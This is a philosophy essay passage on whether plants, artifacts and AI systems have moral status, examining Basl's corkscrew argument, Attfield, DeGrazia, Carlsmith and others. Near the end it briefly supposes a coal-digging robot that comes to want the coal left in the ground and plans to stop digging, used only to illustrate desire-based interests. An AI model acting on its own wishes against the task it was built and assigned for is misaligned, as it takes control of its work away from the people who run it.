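Attfield's view combines two ideas, that small moral weights add up and that the vital interests of sophisticated creatures take priority. An illustrative calculation, using rough or invented figures, shows the effect of each idea separately. Suppose the loss of one human life weighs 1 and the destruction of any bacterium or device weighs one trillionth of that.

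| What someone destroys | Assumed number | Total weight, in human lives |
|---|---|---|
| One laptop | 1 | 0.000000000001 |
| Bacteria killed by one rinse of mouthwash | 10 billion | 0.01 |
| Every computer and phone in the world | 10 billion | 0.01 |
| Bacteria killed by one course of antibiotics | 4 trillion | 4 |
| All bacteria on Earth | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁸ |

With these weights, nobody has to worry about scrapping a laptop. But they also imply that rinsing with mouthwash is as bad as destroying every computer and phone in the world, and that giving a patient life-saving antibiotics is wrong because the bacteria killed count as much as four human lives. The bacteria soon grow back, but an individualist thinks each one matters for its own sake, so a replacement doesn't make up for its death.

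Assigning smaller weights postpones the problem. The antibiotics are permissible only if each bacterium weighs less than a quarter of a trillionth of a life. For all the bacteria on Earth together to weigh less than one person, each must weigh less than 10⁻³⁰ of a life. If each computer and phone had that weight too, all of those in the world would together weigh about 10⁻²⁰ of a life.

Even if each of eight billion people owned a trillion artifacts, there would be more than a hundred million bacteria for every artifact. A biocentrist who rejects teleocentrism because trivial goods might add up to something terrible therefore already has the same problem with bacteria, on a far larger scale. Sentientists may face a version of it too. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong 2025) discusses it in connection with the possibility that insects are sentient and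 that AI systems soon might be.

A strict priority rule avoids the problem of large totals by holding that no number of bacteria or devices can outweigh any interest of a sentient being. It permits giving the patient antibiotics and using mouthwash. But almost everything we do affects some sentient being's interests at least slightly, so the goods of maples and laptops would matter only as tiebreakers. Many biocentrists want more than that, since they think a developer should sometimes give up a little profit to spare an old tree.

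Attfield's priority rule would allow the antibiotics, but it covers only *vital* interests, and fresh breath isn't one. The benefit of the mouthwash would still have to outweigh the sum of ten billion small goods, which in the illustration is a hundredth of a human life.

Carter suggests another possibility, using an example from the political philosopher Brian Barry. Someone with three potatoes and no grapes might trade one potato for five grapes, but want twenty for the second and refuse any number for the last. The exchange rate between two kinds of value can change in the same way. Plants and bacteria could then count against our minor comforts but never justify the loss of something we can't do without.

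This is the most attractive of the three rules, but it doesn't fit well with biocentrism. Carter is a pluralist who trades off different kinds of value, such as the value of human life and the value of life in general, but a biocentrist thinks each organism matters for its own sake. If the value of an additional bacterium shrinks as the total grows, what we owe to one bacterium depends on how many others there are.

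None of these rules gives a biocentrist a reason to exclude artifacts. Whatever rule keeps the interests of bacteria from overwhelming those of humans will also keep the interests of devices from doing so. Someone who accepts one of these rules can accept the first horn with little practical difficulty, though they must give up the claim that only living things count morally.

### Who does extend concern to artifacts

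Some philosophers think artifacts deserve moral concern, but for reasons that have little to do with Basl's. In *Consider the Xenobot*, Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj defend moral concern for xenobots, tiny machines that researchers build from the embryonic cells of an African clawed frog. A computer generates designs, tests how well each performs a task, and improves the best ones for the researchers to build. Xenobots can move through water and heal after damage, and in 2021 the researchers reported that some could copy themselves.

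On the selection account, a xenobot would be an easy case, because the computer selected its design for what the design could do. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj mention goals such as self-repair to show that xenobots meet many of the standards that environmental ethicists set. But they find the strongest support in the fact that xenobots exist as individual things in the physical environment and that people can damage or destroy them. This argument draws on a criterion of "being in existence" that W. Murray Hunt discussed in 1980, and on Hoły-Łuczaj's earlier claim that artifacts matter because people can affect them.

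They then use the philosopher Benjamin Hale's distinction between which things we must consider, what we must consider about them, and how much weight to give it. In their view, we must consider a xenobot simply because it exists, and we must consider everything about it, including its ability to heal and to copy itself. They conclude that it is wrong to stop a xenobot from using these abilities without a good reason, but they don't address how much weight the abilities should have.

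The xenobot is a poor test of the first horn because it consists of living cells, so a biocentrist might count it as an organism and still ignore laptops. The ground that Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj prefer also covers different things than teleological welfare does. A boulder seems to qualify under their ground because it exists and people can smash it, although it has no ends. A computer program has ends because programmers designed it, but Hoły-Łuczaj excludes digital artifacts because they have no physical integrity to lose. The two grounds can even conflict about what is good for the same object, since exploding achieves a land mine's end but destroys the mine.

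Hale himself refuses to extend moral considerability to artifacts. He argued in 2009, as Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj report, that we have already considered an artifact's materials in their natural form, so counting the artifact as well would "double-count" them. This may work against someone who values a pan because it exists, since its iron existed before, but it doesn't work against a teleocentrist. Iron ore has no ends, so considering the ore doesn't account for the good that a pan gets from its design.

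Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj also discuss two writers who argue from people's surroundings and relationships. Migle Laukyte extends deep ecology, which values the whole environment, to the technology that is now part of it. Mark Coeckelbergh argues that social robots have indirect moral standing, partly because of what cruelty to a robot reveals about a person's character. Neither argument requires robots to have a welfare, and Coeckelbergh's doesn't imply that they matter for their own sake.

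Luciano Floridi's information ethics extends moral concern furthest. Floridi holds that everything that exists, considered as a body of information, has at least a minimal worth that other considerations can override. A thermostat and a pebble both have this worth, and neither needs ends to have it. Basl mentions Floridi in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* only to note a difference in vocabulary. He adds that he isn't denying machines every kind of moral status or intrinsic value, so his argument doesn't count against Floridi's view.

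None of these writers is a teleocentrist. Their arguments would help a biocentrist only if she stopped explaining moral status by what is good for a thing in virtue of its ends. If she adopted Floridi's or Hunt's basis for moral status instead, she could still grant it to a maple, but she would also have to grant it to boulders and laptops.

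## The second horn: denying that teleological welfare counts

Someone who finds it absurd to spare a laptop for its own sake can take the other horn of the dilemma and deny that teleological welfare counts morally. But then the maple's welfare doesn't count either. Basl recommends this horn, though he came to it gradually. In 2013 he and Sandler left open whether we have any moral reason to consider an artifact's good. In 2014 he argued that we can ignore such goods in practice. By 2019 he held that they have no direct moral significance, in plants or in artifacts.

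### From an open question to practical irrelevance

In 2013, Basl and Sandler allowed that an artifact's good might have a weaker claim on us than a plant's, or no claim at all, but they didn't say what could justify the difference.

In *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, Basl distinguishes *teleo interests*, which come from a thing's ends, from *psychological interests*, which depend on attitudes such as wanting or disliking something. He assumes for the sake of argument that machines have teleo interests, and reasons as follows:

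1. When people use a machine as its designers intended, they usually further its ends, so there is no conflict of interests.
2. When a conflict does arise, legitimate psychological interests always take precedence over teleo interests.
3. In almost every conflict with a machine, the human interests at stake are legitimate, since people want to learn something, build a better machine or improve their lives.
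4. Therefore, people can ignore the teleo interests of machines in practice.

Step 1 has exceptions. For example, a driver who brakes too hard uses the brakes for their purpose but also wears them out. The argument depends mainly on step 2, which Basl supports with two examples. In one, a person who doesn't want children chooses to be sterilized. This frustrates an end of the person's reproductive organs, but it is permissible because the person's preferences take precedence.

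Basl expects some readers to resist this example because they attach great importance to reproduction, or because the operation frustrates only a few teleo interests. In his other example, biologists grow a million trees and then destroy them to learn something about the origins of plant life. He thinks the experiment is permissible if it has no harmful side effects, even though its only immediate benefit is to satisfy our curiosity.

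These examples show at most that psychological interests outweigh teleo interests when the two conflict. An interest that is always outweighed in such conflicts can still count when nothing else is at stake. The sterilization example also has another possible explanation, since a person may have the right to decide what happens to her own body whatever her organs' ends are worth.

Basl discusses a version of the first problem in which someone destroys a million trees or computers for no good reason, so that no legitimate interest outweighs theirs. He replies that few people want to do this and that it would be wrong anyway because of its effects on others. When an act is wrong for several reasons, it is hard to tell whether the trees' interests make it worse. This reply is fair for practical purposes, but it leaves open whether those interests have any weight.

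Basl also considers conflicts that involve only teleo interests, such as the one between a parasitic plant and its host. He says that if no agent is involved, nobody has to decide what to do, and if one is, somebody's psychological interests will also be at stake and will take precedence. But a hiker with a knife might notice a vine strangling a young tree and not care which plant survives. Basl admits that someone could be equally indifferent to two chess computers playing each other, but says we aren't actually in that situation, because people run such games for science and education. Hikers do sometimes come across such vines, so his argument that we can ignore teleo interests works better for machines than for plants.

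Finally, someone could deny that curiosity justifies destroying a million trees. Basl concedes he has little to say to this person, because any thought experiment he offered would beg the question.

### The argument of 2019

The later argument is less open to that charge because it starts from a judgment about artifacts that biocentrists usually share. In outline, the reasoning of *The Moral Irrelevance of Biological Welfare* is as follows:

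1. A corkscrew has the same kind of welfare as a maple.
2. If that kind of welfare were enough to make a thing morally considerable, the corkscrew would be considerable.
3. The corkscrew is not considerable.
4. Therefore, that kind of welfare isn't enough to make anything considerable, including the maple.

Taylor and Varner both tried hard to exclude machines from moral concern, so they could hardly dismiss step 3 as a sentientist's prejudice. Basl also supports step 3 with his case against teleocentrism. He concludes that, on balance, the most justified position is that not all welfare matters.

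Feinberg and Sapontzis used the older objection from artifacts to deny that functional organization gives plants interests. Basl applies the same kind of reasoning at a later step in the argument. He accepts that the corkscrew has a welfare and rejects only the conclusion that this welfare counts.

In the fifth chapter of his book, Basl says it is a mistake to reject biocentrism just because it implies that artifacts have a welfare. His version of the objection to biocentrism has an advantage over this older one because it lets us keep the ordinary judgment that acid rain is bad for maples.

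But his version depends more heavily on the claim that plants and artifacts have the same kind of welfare. If Moosavi is right that artifacts have no interests of their own, the corkscrew example gives us no evidence about whether a plant's interests matter. She agrees with Basl that showing a plant has interests doesn't settle whether they matter, since she thinks having interests is at best necessary for being morally considerable.

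### Running the argument backwards

A biocentrist may be more confident that maples matter morally than that corkscrews don't. She can then accept steps 1 and 2 but reverse the rest of the argument. On her view, the maple's welfare makes it morally considerable, and the corkscrew has the same kind of welfare, so the corkscrew is morally considerable too.

This reasoning is as valid as Basl's, but it leads to teleocentrism, so it can't save the view that only living things matter. It would appeal to someone who cares more about including plants than about excluding artifacts, but few biocentrists seem to have that preference. According to Dunnington, Basl concludes by listing four replies still open to biocentrists. They can deny that the best version of biocentrism makes mindless organisms morally considerable, deny that teleology explains a plant's welfare, deny that selection explains teleology,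 or find another way to separate organisms from artifacts and groups. None of these replies, nor either of the two that Dunnington adds, involves accepting that corkscrews matter.

The reversed argument also requires more than certainty that maples matter. To reach its conclusion about corkscrews, someone must be sure that maples matter because of their teleological welfare. If she doubts that explanation, she can agree with Basl about teleological welfare and look for another reason why maples matter.

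Basl's step 3 doesn't require an explanation in the same way. We can be confident that corkscrews aren't morally considerable without having a theory of what makes things considerable. This gives him an advantage, because people are usually more certain about whether a thing matters than about why.

### Are we fair to corkscrews?

The judgment that corkscrews don't matter morally is more widely shared than the judgment that trees do, since sentientists and biocentrists both accept the first. But agreement is weak evidence if something has distorted everyone's judgment in the same direction. People own artifacts, profit from using them and replace them when they break, which may give them reasons to ignore any claims artifacts have. Slave owners had similar reasons to ignore the claims of the people they enslaved.

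Basl and Sandler gave a reason of this kind in 2013, when they asked why it should matter if we act in ways that are bad for artifacts, since we create them to serve our purposes. But in the same paper they argued that being made for use doesn't stop a thing from having a good of its own. They would need a further argument to show that it stops that good from mattering. If being made for use did have that effect, a biocentrist could explain why a wild maple counts and a corkscrew doesn't, but designed bacteria wouldn't count either.

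To remove the effects of ownership and replacement, imagine that explorers on a distant planet find a thermostat still regulating the temperature of an empty building. Its makers died out long ago. Nobody owns it, nobody could build another, and the explorers have recorded everything about it anyone might want to know. Most people would probably not think that switching it off wronged the thermostat. A teleocentrist could reply that we judge this way out of habit, because we are used to thermostats that belong to us. That is possible, but the same suspicion applies to any judgment about an unfamiliar case.

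The judgment about trees may also be distorted. Many people who feel that an old oak matters for its own sake also admire its beauty and age and know that it shelters birds. Biocentrism implies that a bacterium has a welfare of the same kind, but few people feel much concern for one. Ownership and replacement also seem to affect how much concern people feel for plants. Shoppers buy lettuces, use them up and buy more, and most probably think about a lettuce much as they think about a corkscrew.

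Comparing an ancient oak with a kitchen corkscrew would therefore be misleading. It is fairer to compare the corkscrew with a lettuce, or the abandoned thermostat with a wild weed. In these pairs, the plant seems to matter more than the artifact by a much smaller margin. We might take artifacts more seriously after correcting for ownership and plants less seriously after correcting for beauty and age, so neither correction clearly favors the biocentrist.

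### What reflective equilibrium can settle

In the introduction to his book, Basl defends the method of *reflective equilibrium*. Someone who uses it compares her judgments about particular cases with general principles and revises whichever she has less reason to keep, until they fit together. She may revise any judgment or principle. For this dilemma, she starts with four claims that cannot all be true.

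| Claim | Who gives it up | What that person then has to accept or explain |
|---|---|---|
| A. A maple is considerable because of its teleological welfare. | Basl | The maple can be harmed, but that harm doesn't count for its own sake. |
| B. A corkscrew has the same kind of welfare. | Moosavi | Some other account has to give plants a good and leave corkscrews out. |
| C. The same kind of welfare has the same claim to be considered, wherever it occurs. | A biocentrist who says that only a living thing's welfare counts | Being alive has to make a moral difference. |
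| D. A corkscrew is not considerable. | A teleocentrist | There is some reason to spare a laptop for its own sake. |

The method can show that a biocentrist who accepts B, C and D has to give up A. It can also show how much someone's confidence in some of the claims should affect their confidence in the others. Because at least one claim is false, the probabilities they assign to each claim being false must add up to at least 100 percent.

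Suppose she thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B is false, a 10 percent chance that C is and a 1 percent chance that D is. These add up to 31 percent, so she should think there is at least a 69 percent chance that A is false. Suppose a committed biocentrist instead thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that A is false and a 1 percent chance that D is. For her, the chances that B and C are false must add up to at least 89 percent. She should suspect that the selection account is wrong or that plants and corkscrews differ in some important way, even if she can't yet say how.

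Both people are consistent, and the method doesn't determine how confident they should have been at the start. It does require them to look for explanations of their confidence, including the possible effects of ownership and beauty. The biocentrist also has to keep believing in an error or a difference that nobody has convincingly identified. Basl's phrase "on balance" suits this kind of argument. He has a good case that we lose less by giving up A than by giving up any of the others, but someone who starts with enough confidence in A can reasonably disagree.

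### Welfare that doesn't matter

Basl's position requires giving up an assumption shared by both sides of the older debate, that having a welfare guarantees moral status. On his final view, the welfare of a mindless thing matters only so far as it matters to sentient beings. Acid rain makes a maple worse off, but we have a reason to prevent this only if someone benefits from the tree or cares about it, or if the rain harms sentient beings in other ways.

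This sounds odd, because calling something a harm usually implies a reason to prevent it. If a maple's welfare never gives anyone such a reason by itself, it is unclear why we should call it welfare. *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)* mentions an alternative, for which Basl cites the philosophers Jeff Behrends and Connie Rosati. On this view, ends determine only *relative goods*. Water is good for a maple in the sense that it helps bring about one of the tree's ends, much as dry wood is good for a fire, but it doesn't follow that the tree has a welfare.

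For plants and corkscrews, the two views have the same practical results. Basl's is better suited to persuading biocentrists, because he doesn't ask them to deny that a maple can be harmed. But it leaves him with more to explain. If some welfare doesn't matter, a sentientist has to show not only that a dog has a welfare but also why the dog's welfare matters when the maple's doesn't, perhaps by appealing to the dog's experience.

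The choice between the two views also affects how we describe people. A person's heart, liver and limbs have ends, just as a maple's leaves do. If Basl is right that achieving these ends is a kind of welfare, a person who loses a working organ is worse off in one respect, even if she wanted to lose it and never misses it. Basl then has to say whether that loss counts.

### A healthy limb

Basl traces the implications of his argument for environmental ethics, emerging technologies, philosophy more broadly, and medicine. A difficult medical case is a patient who experiences a healthy limb as alien and asks a surgeon to amputate it.

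*Body integrity identity disorder (BIID)* (2009) describes this condition as extremely rare. Some people with it want to lose one or more healthy limbs, while others want to be paralyzed. Some injure themselves or ask surgeons to operate. The article reports that no psychotherapy or drug treatment was known to work at the time.

Knight and Rehman (2026), in *At What Cost?*, argue that doctors should reconsider surgery for the disorder despite its apparent success. They call the desired operation mutilation in the technical sense, because the limb is otherwise healthy. They also cite a 2012 study of 54 people with the disorder, 48 of whom said they constantly had dissonant feelings about the limb, with only brief relief.

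Suppose a surgeon refuses to operate. She might worry that the patient will regret the loss, that the desire will pass, or that life without the limb will be harder than the patient expects. These are concerns about the patient's experience and choices, so Basl can accept them. She might instead say that a healthy leg is worth preserving just because it is healthy. On Basl's view, that reason has no weight of its own, because the leg's ability to support the body is part of the patient's teleological welfare, which doesn't count directly.

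This example shows a difference between his 2014 and 2019 positions. In 2014 he held that *legitimate* psychological interests take precedence over teleo interests. A surgeon could accept that and still refuse to operate, by arguing that the patient's desire is a symptom of a disorder and therefore not legitimate. The health of the leg might then justify refusing. On his 2019 view it can't, even if the desire isn't legitimate, so the surgeon has to show that operating would be bad for the patient in some other way or would violate some other duty.

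The example of sterilization suggests that Basl is right to give health so little weight. On the selection account, reproduction is one of an organism's most general ends. If frustrating an end were bad in itself, and worse for more general ends, then sterilizing someone would be worse than removing a finger. But most people would think that losing a finger is worse for a patient who wants no children and uses all ten fingers. They seem to judge by how the operation will affect the patient's life, and to give little or no weight to the ends of her organs.

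However, the argument about corkscrews doesn't establish this conclusion about patients, because it shows at most that teleological welfare can't *make* something morally considerable. A patient is already considerable because she has a mind, and perhaps her health then counts along with her other interests. Basl's 2014 paper describes a good that works somewhat like this. Sam and Sham have lives that seem identical to them, but Sam's wife is faithful and Sham's secretly isn't. Basl thinks Sam has the better life, even if Sham sincerely says he wouldn't care. He also thinks this kind of authenticity improves a life only for a being with the right mental capacities. A defender of health could likewise say that a working leg matters in a person even though a working root doesn't matter in a maple.

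Basl could answer that the two cases differ. A maple can't have an authentic life, so authenticity can't count in its case. But a maple can be healthy, and if health matters in a person and not in a tree, we need an explanation of what the mind adds. The obvious one is that people care about their health and need it for what they want to do. That makes health important to almost every patient, but it doesn't give a healthy limb any weight against the settled wishes of a patient who would be better off without it.

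The same question arises when a patient can't have wishes. In a footnote to his 2014 paper, Basl says that often the best we can do for someone in a coma is to help satisfy their teleo interests. If the patient may wake up, his later view supports the same care, because she will need a working body. If she will never wake up, her working heart and lungs give no direct reason to continue treatment, and the remaining reasons depend on what she wanted earlier and on the people who care about her. A biocentrist must give her body's continued functioning some weight even then, because her body is still a living organism.

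## Which answer sentientists and environmental ethicists give

Sentientists already think that maples have no moral status, so they should be happy with Basl's conclusion. They may still object to his argument, because he grants that maples have a welfare, which most sentientists deny. In the introduction to his 2019 book, Basl describes a "comfortable stalemate" between sentientists and biocentrists and hopes to break it, though he expects few on either side to like the result.

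### Denying that plants have interests

Singer holds that nothing without feelings has interests. If he is right, neither the maple nor the thermostat has a good, so the dilemma does not arise. Accepting his view means rejecting premise 2, that a plant's ends give it a good, and therefore premise 1 as well.

DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, defends a version of this answer. He says that a being has moral status if and only if it has interests, moral agents have obligations about how to treat it, and those obligations are based on its interests. It must have a "sake" for which others can act, and he argues that plants don't have one. A car needs oil to run well, a painting needs protection from vandals to stay beautiful, and the moon needs to avoid destruction to keep existing. Yet nobody concludes that the moon has an interest in existing. Each need is relative to an outcome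 that doesn't matter to the car, the painting or the moon, and DeGrazia thinks the same is true of a plant's need for water.

The moon is a poor comparison because it has no ends. A biocentrist says that selection determines which outcomes are a plant's ends, not that whatever a thing needs in order to continue is good for it. Selection never favored anything about the moon. The car is a better comparison, but Basl agrees that the car and the plant are alike and concludes that both have interests. To decide between him and DeGrazia, we need a reason to think that interests require feelings.

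Sumner distinguished welfare from excellence. A person's welfare is how well her life goes *for her*, and her likes and dislikes supply a standpoint from which to judge this. A theory that leaves out attitudes must supply that standpoint some other way. Sumner thought that no such theory had done so, though he didn't claim that none could. Basl would say that a maple's ends supply the standpoint because they are the maple's own. But that isn't enough, since a woman's height is also her own and this doesn't make it good for her to be tall.

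### Basl's complaint about welfare

Basl thinks that sentientists who reason this way have the wrong theory of welfare. According to Dunnington's review of the book, Basl finds serious problems with hedonist and preference theories, which make welfare depend on having a mind, and favors an objective-list theory.

Basl illustrates this kind of problem with Sham, the deceived husband in his 2014 paper. If Sham is worse off than Sam, something can be bad for a person who neither feels nor minds it. The example weakens the connection between caring and interests that DeGrazia relies on when he argues that beings who can't care what happens to them have no interests.

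DeGrazia can still say that a being must have feelings to have any welfare, while allowing that its welfare includes some things it never feels. Basl himself holds that only beings with minds can benefit from authenticity. His objection therefore works against someone who argues that plants have no welfare because welfare is only pleasure. A more careful sentientist can accept an objective list theory of welfare and still exclude plants, provided she can explain why a being must have feelings to have welfare.

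DeGrazia also says that even if plants have interests, those interests are too slight to give them a substantial moral status, and he cites a 2020 paper by Basl and Joseph Bowen in support. This concedes more than Basl's final position does. A slight interest still counts for something, so DeGrazia would need one of the rules that keep the interests of bacteria from outweighing those of people.

### Why feelings might matter where ends do not

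Basl accepts that the maple has a welfare and rejects only premise 1. But as Dunnington observes, Basl tries to undermine biocentrism and holism without defending sentientism. A sentientist who uses his argument still has to explain why a dog's welfare counts when a maple's doesn't.

An example from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay on the moral status of AI systems provides part of an explanation. He asks readers to imagine wondering, just before a root canal, whether the anesthetic has worked. He uses the example to show what is at stake in asking whether a being can suffer, but it also separates feelings from ends. The drill does the same thing to the tooth with or without the anesthetic, and the procedure affects whatever ends the patient's body has about equally. But the anesthetic changes how the procedure feels, and the patient has good reason to care about that.

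Carlsmith also describes the case of Jeffrey Lawson, a newborn whose doctor paralyzed him but gave him no anesthetic for open heart surgery. The doctor told the baby's mother that nobody had ever demonstrated that babies feel pain. Someone who considered only the baby's biological ends would miss almost everything that was terrible about this operation, because they would see little difference between it and the same operation under anesthetic, apart from any effect of the pain on his recovery.

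These cases show that feelings matter in a way that ends can't explain. But both could count, so to show that ends count for nothing, we need cases in which a person's ends are set back without hurting her feelings or going against her wishes. In Basl's example of someone who chooses sterilization, very little seems to be lost. So our judgments change much more when only the feelings change than when only the ends do.

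A biocentrist can object that all these examples involve beings with minds, whose feelings may overshadow everything else. Perhaps a maple's ends matter because they are all it has. But then a failing root would matter in a maple even though a failing organ that bothers no one doesn't matter in a person, and the biocentrist would have to explain why having a mind makes ends count for less.

She might also turn to Goodpaster's 1978 article, where he suggested that feelings evolved because they help animals notice and avoid threats to life. He quoted Mark Lipsey's comparison of pleasure to applause, which signals a job well done but isn't the job. If feelings exist to serve life, it seems odd to care about feelings but not about the life they serve.

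But the reason a capacity evolved need not be the reason it matters. Parents may love their children because such love once helped spread their ancestors' genes, but it doesn't follow that spreading genes is what they should care about. Goodpaster's argument also runs into the problem with artifacts, because if the job is what matters, a corkscrew has one too.

DeGrazia suggests that much of the point of ascribing moral status is to recognize that certain beings are vulnerable and that we ought to respond to their vulnerability. He accepts the surprising consequence that a perfect and omnipotent God, whom nothing could harm, would deserve reverence but have no moral status. The suggestion is attractive, but it doesn't exclude plants by itself. Acid rain can wreck a maple, so the tree is vulnerable in the ordinary sense. DeGrazia must mean that only a being with feelings is vulnerable in the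 relevant way, and a biocentrist will ask him to justify that restriction.

The defender of life-centered ethics may feel that she has been held to a stricter standard than the sentientist. When she said that a bacterium counts because it is alive, Basl asked what life adds to having ends. A sentientist who says that a dog counts because it feels seems to be giving the same sort of answer. But the sentientist's answer has better support, because an anesthetic changes what a patient feels while leaving the patient's ends much as they were, and nearly everyone agrees that this change matters. A similar test for life would compare two things with the same ends, only one of which is alive. A designed bacterium and a self-repairing robot come close, but few people have a firm opinion about which of them matters more.

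This reasoning doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness. Carlsmith discusses *illusionists*, who think consciousness doesn't exist, or at least not in the form we imagine. He suspects they can hate stubbing a toe as much as anyone. An illusionist sentientist would still want the anesthetic, though she would need another description of what it takes away.

### A robot that minds being late

DeGrazia applies his view to a robot whose job is to get a child to school on time. If the robot merely arrives late, only the family has something to complain about. But if it cared about arriving on time and felt frustrated when it failed, DeGrazia thinks it would be sentient, even without a sense of touch, and would have interests of its own. The robot's purpose is the same in both cases, so it can't be the source of those interests.

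Basl would instead say that the unfeeling robot has a welfare that doesn't count. But he and DeGrazia would give its owners the same advice, and both would reject the idea that the feeling robot matters less because it isn't alive. DeGrazia calls that idea "biologism." To the objection that we treat living people differently from corpses, he replies that corpses lack moral status because they have no mental life. He would change his mind about a corpse if someone convinced him that it was sentient. This reply is weaker against biocentrists than he might like, since they can say that a corpse lacks status because it no longer pursues any ends.

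The sentientist's line can be hard to apply in practice, because a robot's designers can say what it is for but may be unable to say whether it feels anything. With a lobster, we can look for similarities to our own nervous system and consider our shared evolutionary past, but neither kind of evidence is available for an ordinary robot. DeGrazia describes two tests from Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner. The first involves gradually replacing damaged parts of a patient's brain with microchips and checking whether any conscious experience has disappeared, to find out whether the chips' material can support consciousness. The second involves interviewing a robot about ideas such as an afterlife or an out-of-body experience, which are hard to discuss convincingly without being conscious. Babies and cats would fail the interview, so failing it doesn't show that something lacks consciousness.

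### Desires or agency without feelings

A robot could also be conscious without finding anything pleasant or unpleasant. DeGrazia says that such a robot would have no interests, but he takes seriously an objection that the philosopher Frances Kamm put to him. Kamm imagines angel-like beings who have no pleasant or unpleasant experiences but prefer to act on their moral values. Stopping them from doing so seems to set back their interests.

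DeGrazia tentatively replies that these beings either care about their aims, and so will tend to feel frustrated when they fail, or are completely indifferent, and so cannot be hurt. The weak point is his assumption that caring involves feeling. Imagine an angel who plans for years to help a stranger, gives up other projects to do it, and feels nothing when the plan fails. It seems wrong to call her indifferent. For readers who agree, DeGrazia offers a "friendly amendment" under which a being has moral status if it is conscious and has either feelings or values.

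Carlsmith asks whether moral status requires consciousness at all. He wonders what people respond to when they sense someone looking back at them, and mentions that they may be treating the other being as something with beliefs and desires. He leaves the question for later essays. Someone who thinks consciousness isn't necessary could hold that an AI system with real desires, or the ability to choose and pursue its own goals, would matter even if it felt nothing.

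Like biocentrism, that position counts beings that feel nothing, but it is based on desires rather than ends. On Basl's account, a thing's end comes from its history, whereas a desire is part of how a being now thinks and acts. Suppose engineers build a robot to dig coal, and it comes to want the coal left in the ground and makes plans to stop digging. Digging still achieves the robot's end, so it is good for the robot on the teleological account, but it is bad for the robot if desires matter instead.

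Basl's argument therefore doesn't count against this position. He uses the corkscrew to show that having ends isn't enough for moral status, and someone who bases status on desires can agree, because corkscrews and maples don't want anything. In the terms of his 2014 paper, a desire gives rise to a psychological interest, not a teleo interest. Some philosophers think a state counts as a desire only if it has the right selection history. Even on their view, the history would matter only because it helps make the state a desire.

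Defining desire too loosely brings back the problem of artifacts with interests. If any state that pushes a system toward a target is a desire, then a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees. Carlsmith warns about the harm of seeing moral status where there is none. He imagines people failing to cure smallpox because their pipettes and laptops might be moral patients, or saving two teddy bears from a fire instead of one child. To avoid such results, a defender of this position has to require more than steering toward a target, perhaps the ability to weigh one goal against another and give one up.

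Schweitzer's version of life-centered ethics would fit here if we took his talk of a will to live literally, because a maple's will would be much more like a desire than like a corkscrew's purpose. But roots can grow toward water without the tree wanting anything, and modern biocentrists prefer not to rely on a will that no one can detect.

### Biocentrists who stop at living things

Attfield and the early Varner both keep the boundary of moral concern at life, but they reject different premises. Attfield bases a plant's good on its essential capacities, so he doesn't need to appeal to selection and rejects premise 2. His account may have faults, but Basl's argument doesn't force Attfield to choose between extending moral concern to artifacts and denying it to plants.

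In 1998, Varner did use selection to argue that plants have interests. He started with a cat named Nanci, who badly wants to go outside, where she might have an accident or catch fleas. She has an interest in staying in, even though she doesn't know it. Varner thought an animal's desires couldn't fully explain such interests, so he argued that animals like Nanci also have biological interests, based on the functions their parts acquired through natural selection. He argued that plants have only biological interests. Because he required *natural* selection, he rejected premise 3.

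A sentientist can explain Nanci's case without appealing to biological interests, since flea bites itch and accidents hurt. The example of the smoker who doesn't care about quitting has the same weakness.

Varner's later position is less clear. His 2012 book on animal minds used R. M. Hare's utilitarianism and distinguished persons, near-persons and merely sentient animals. Plants don't appear in that ranking, which is unsurprising because it ranks animals. By endorsing Basl's book, Varner effectively gave up his old defense of the boundary between organisms and artifacts, but it is unclear from the endorsement whether he would now count the corkscrew or stop counting the maple.

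Sandler also hasn't chosen a side of the dilemma in his work with Basl, since their 2013 paper left premise 4 undecided. Basl says he drew on many of their joint arguments for his book, and he thanks Sandler for talking him out of bad views over the years, but this doesn't make Sandler responsible for the book's conclusion.

McShane has criticized several positions without adopting one, and she leaves open which of the five claims she lists should be rejected. Her criticism of the selection account doesn't make her a sentientist. In earlier work she argued that the main biocentrist argument against holism fails, partly because biologists now recognize several different roles in selection, none of which belongs to all organisms and only to organisms. She added that this doesn't show holism to be true.

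### Basing status on something other than welfare

A biocentrist could agree with Sumner that plants have no welfare but say that they have *health*. Biologists talk about diseased elms without supposing that elms have feelings, and on this proposal, anything that can be healthy or sick is a candidate for moral concern. The proposal has some appeal because it fits how people talk about plants, and people don't describe artifacts such as corkscrews as healthy or sick.

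But defenders of the proposal explain health as the normal functioning of a thing's parts, and a laptop's parts can function normally too. If "health" just means normal functioning in living things, the biocentrist is again saying that organisms count because they are alive. And if the functions come from selection, a maple's health is very close to what Basl calls its teleological welfare, and calling it health doesn't explain why it should count.

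Other philosophers appeal to a thing's origin. In *Restitutive Restoration*, Basl discusses Robert Elliot's comparison between a restored landscape and a forged work of art. A perfect copy of a Bernini sculpture lacks some of the original's value because Bernini didn't make it. In the same way, Elliot argued, a perfect copy of a wild valley lacks some of the valley's value because people made the copy. Eric Katz went further and called restored landscapes artifacts, whose creation expresses human domination over nature.

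Elliot and Katz think the line between nature and artifacts matters a great deal, for reasons that don't depend on whether artifacts such as corkscrews have welfare. Origin seems to affect how much we should value a place, but a valley can have a precious history without our owing the valley anything. This weakness is different from the biocentrist's. Basl also points out that origin is only one source of value, so a restored valley might be worth more than the original if it now shelters a species that has become rare.

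### Valuing ecosystems directly

Holists look beyond individual organisms. Leopold judged an action by whether it helps keep the community of living things intact, stable and beautiful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he left later philosophers to find a theory that would justify this. Rolston argued that it would be wrong to wipe out a rare butterfly to raise the price of collectors' specimens. In his view, the loss of a species is a loss of genetic possibilities, and causing it on purpose shows disrespect for the processes that produce living things.

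None of the four premises is about wholes such as species and ecosystems, so a holist can accept or reject any of them. Basl argues that these wholes have no teleological welfare. This is a problem for holists who claim otherwise, but Rolston doesn't mention the welfare of a species in his reasons for saving the butterfly. McShane notes that anyone who values biodiversity without claiming that it is good *for* something must also explain why it is good and how to weigh it against the welfare of individuals when the two conflict.

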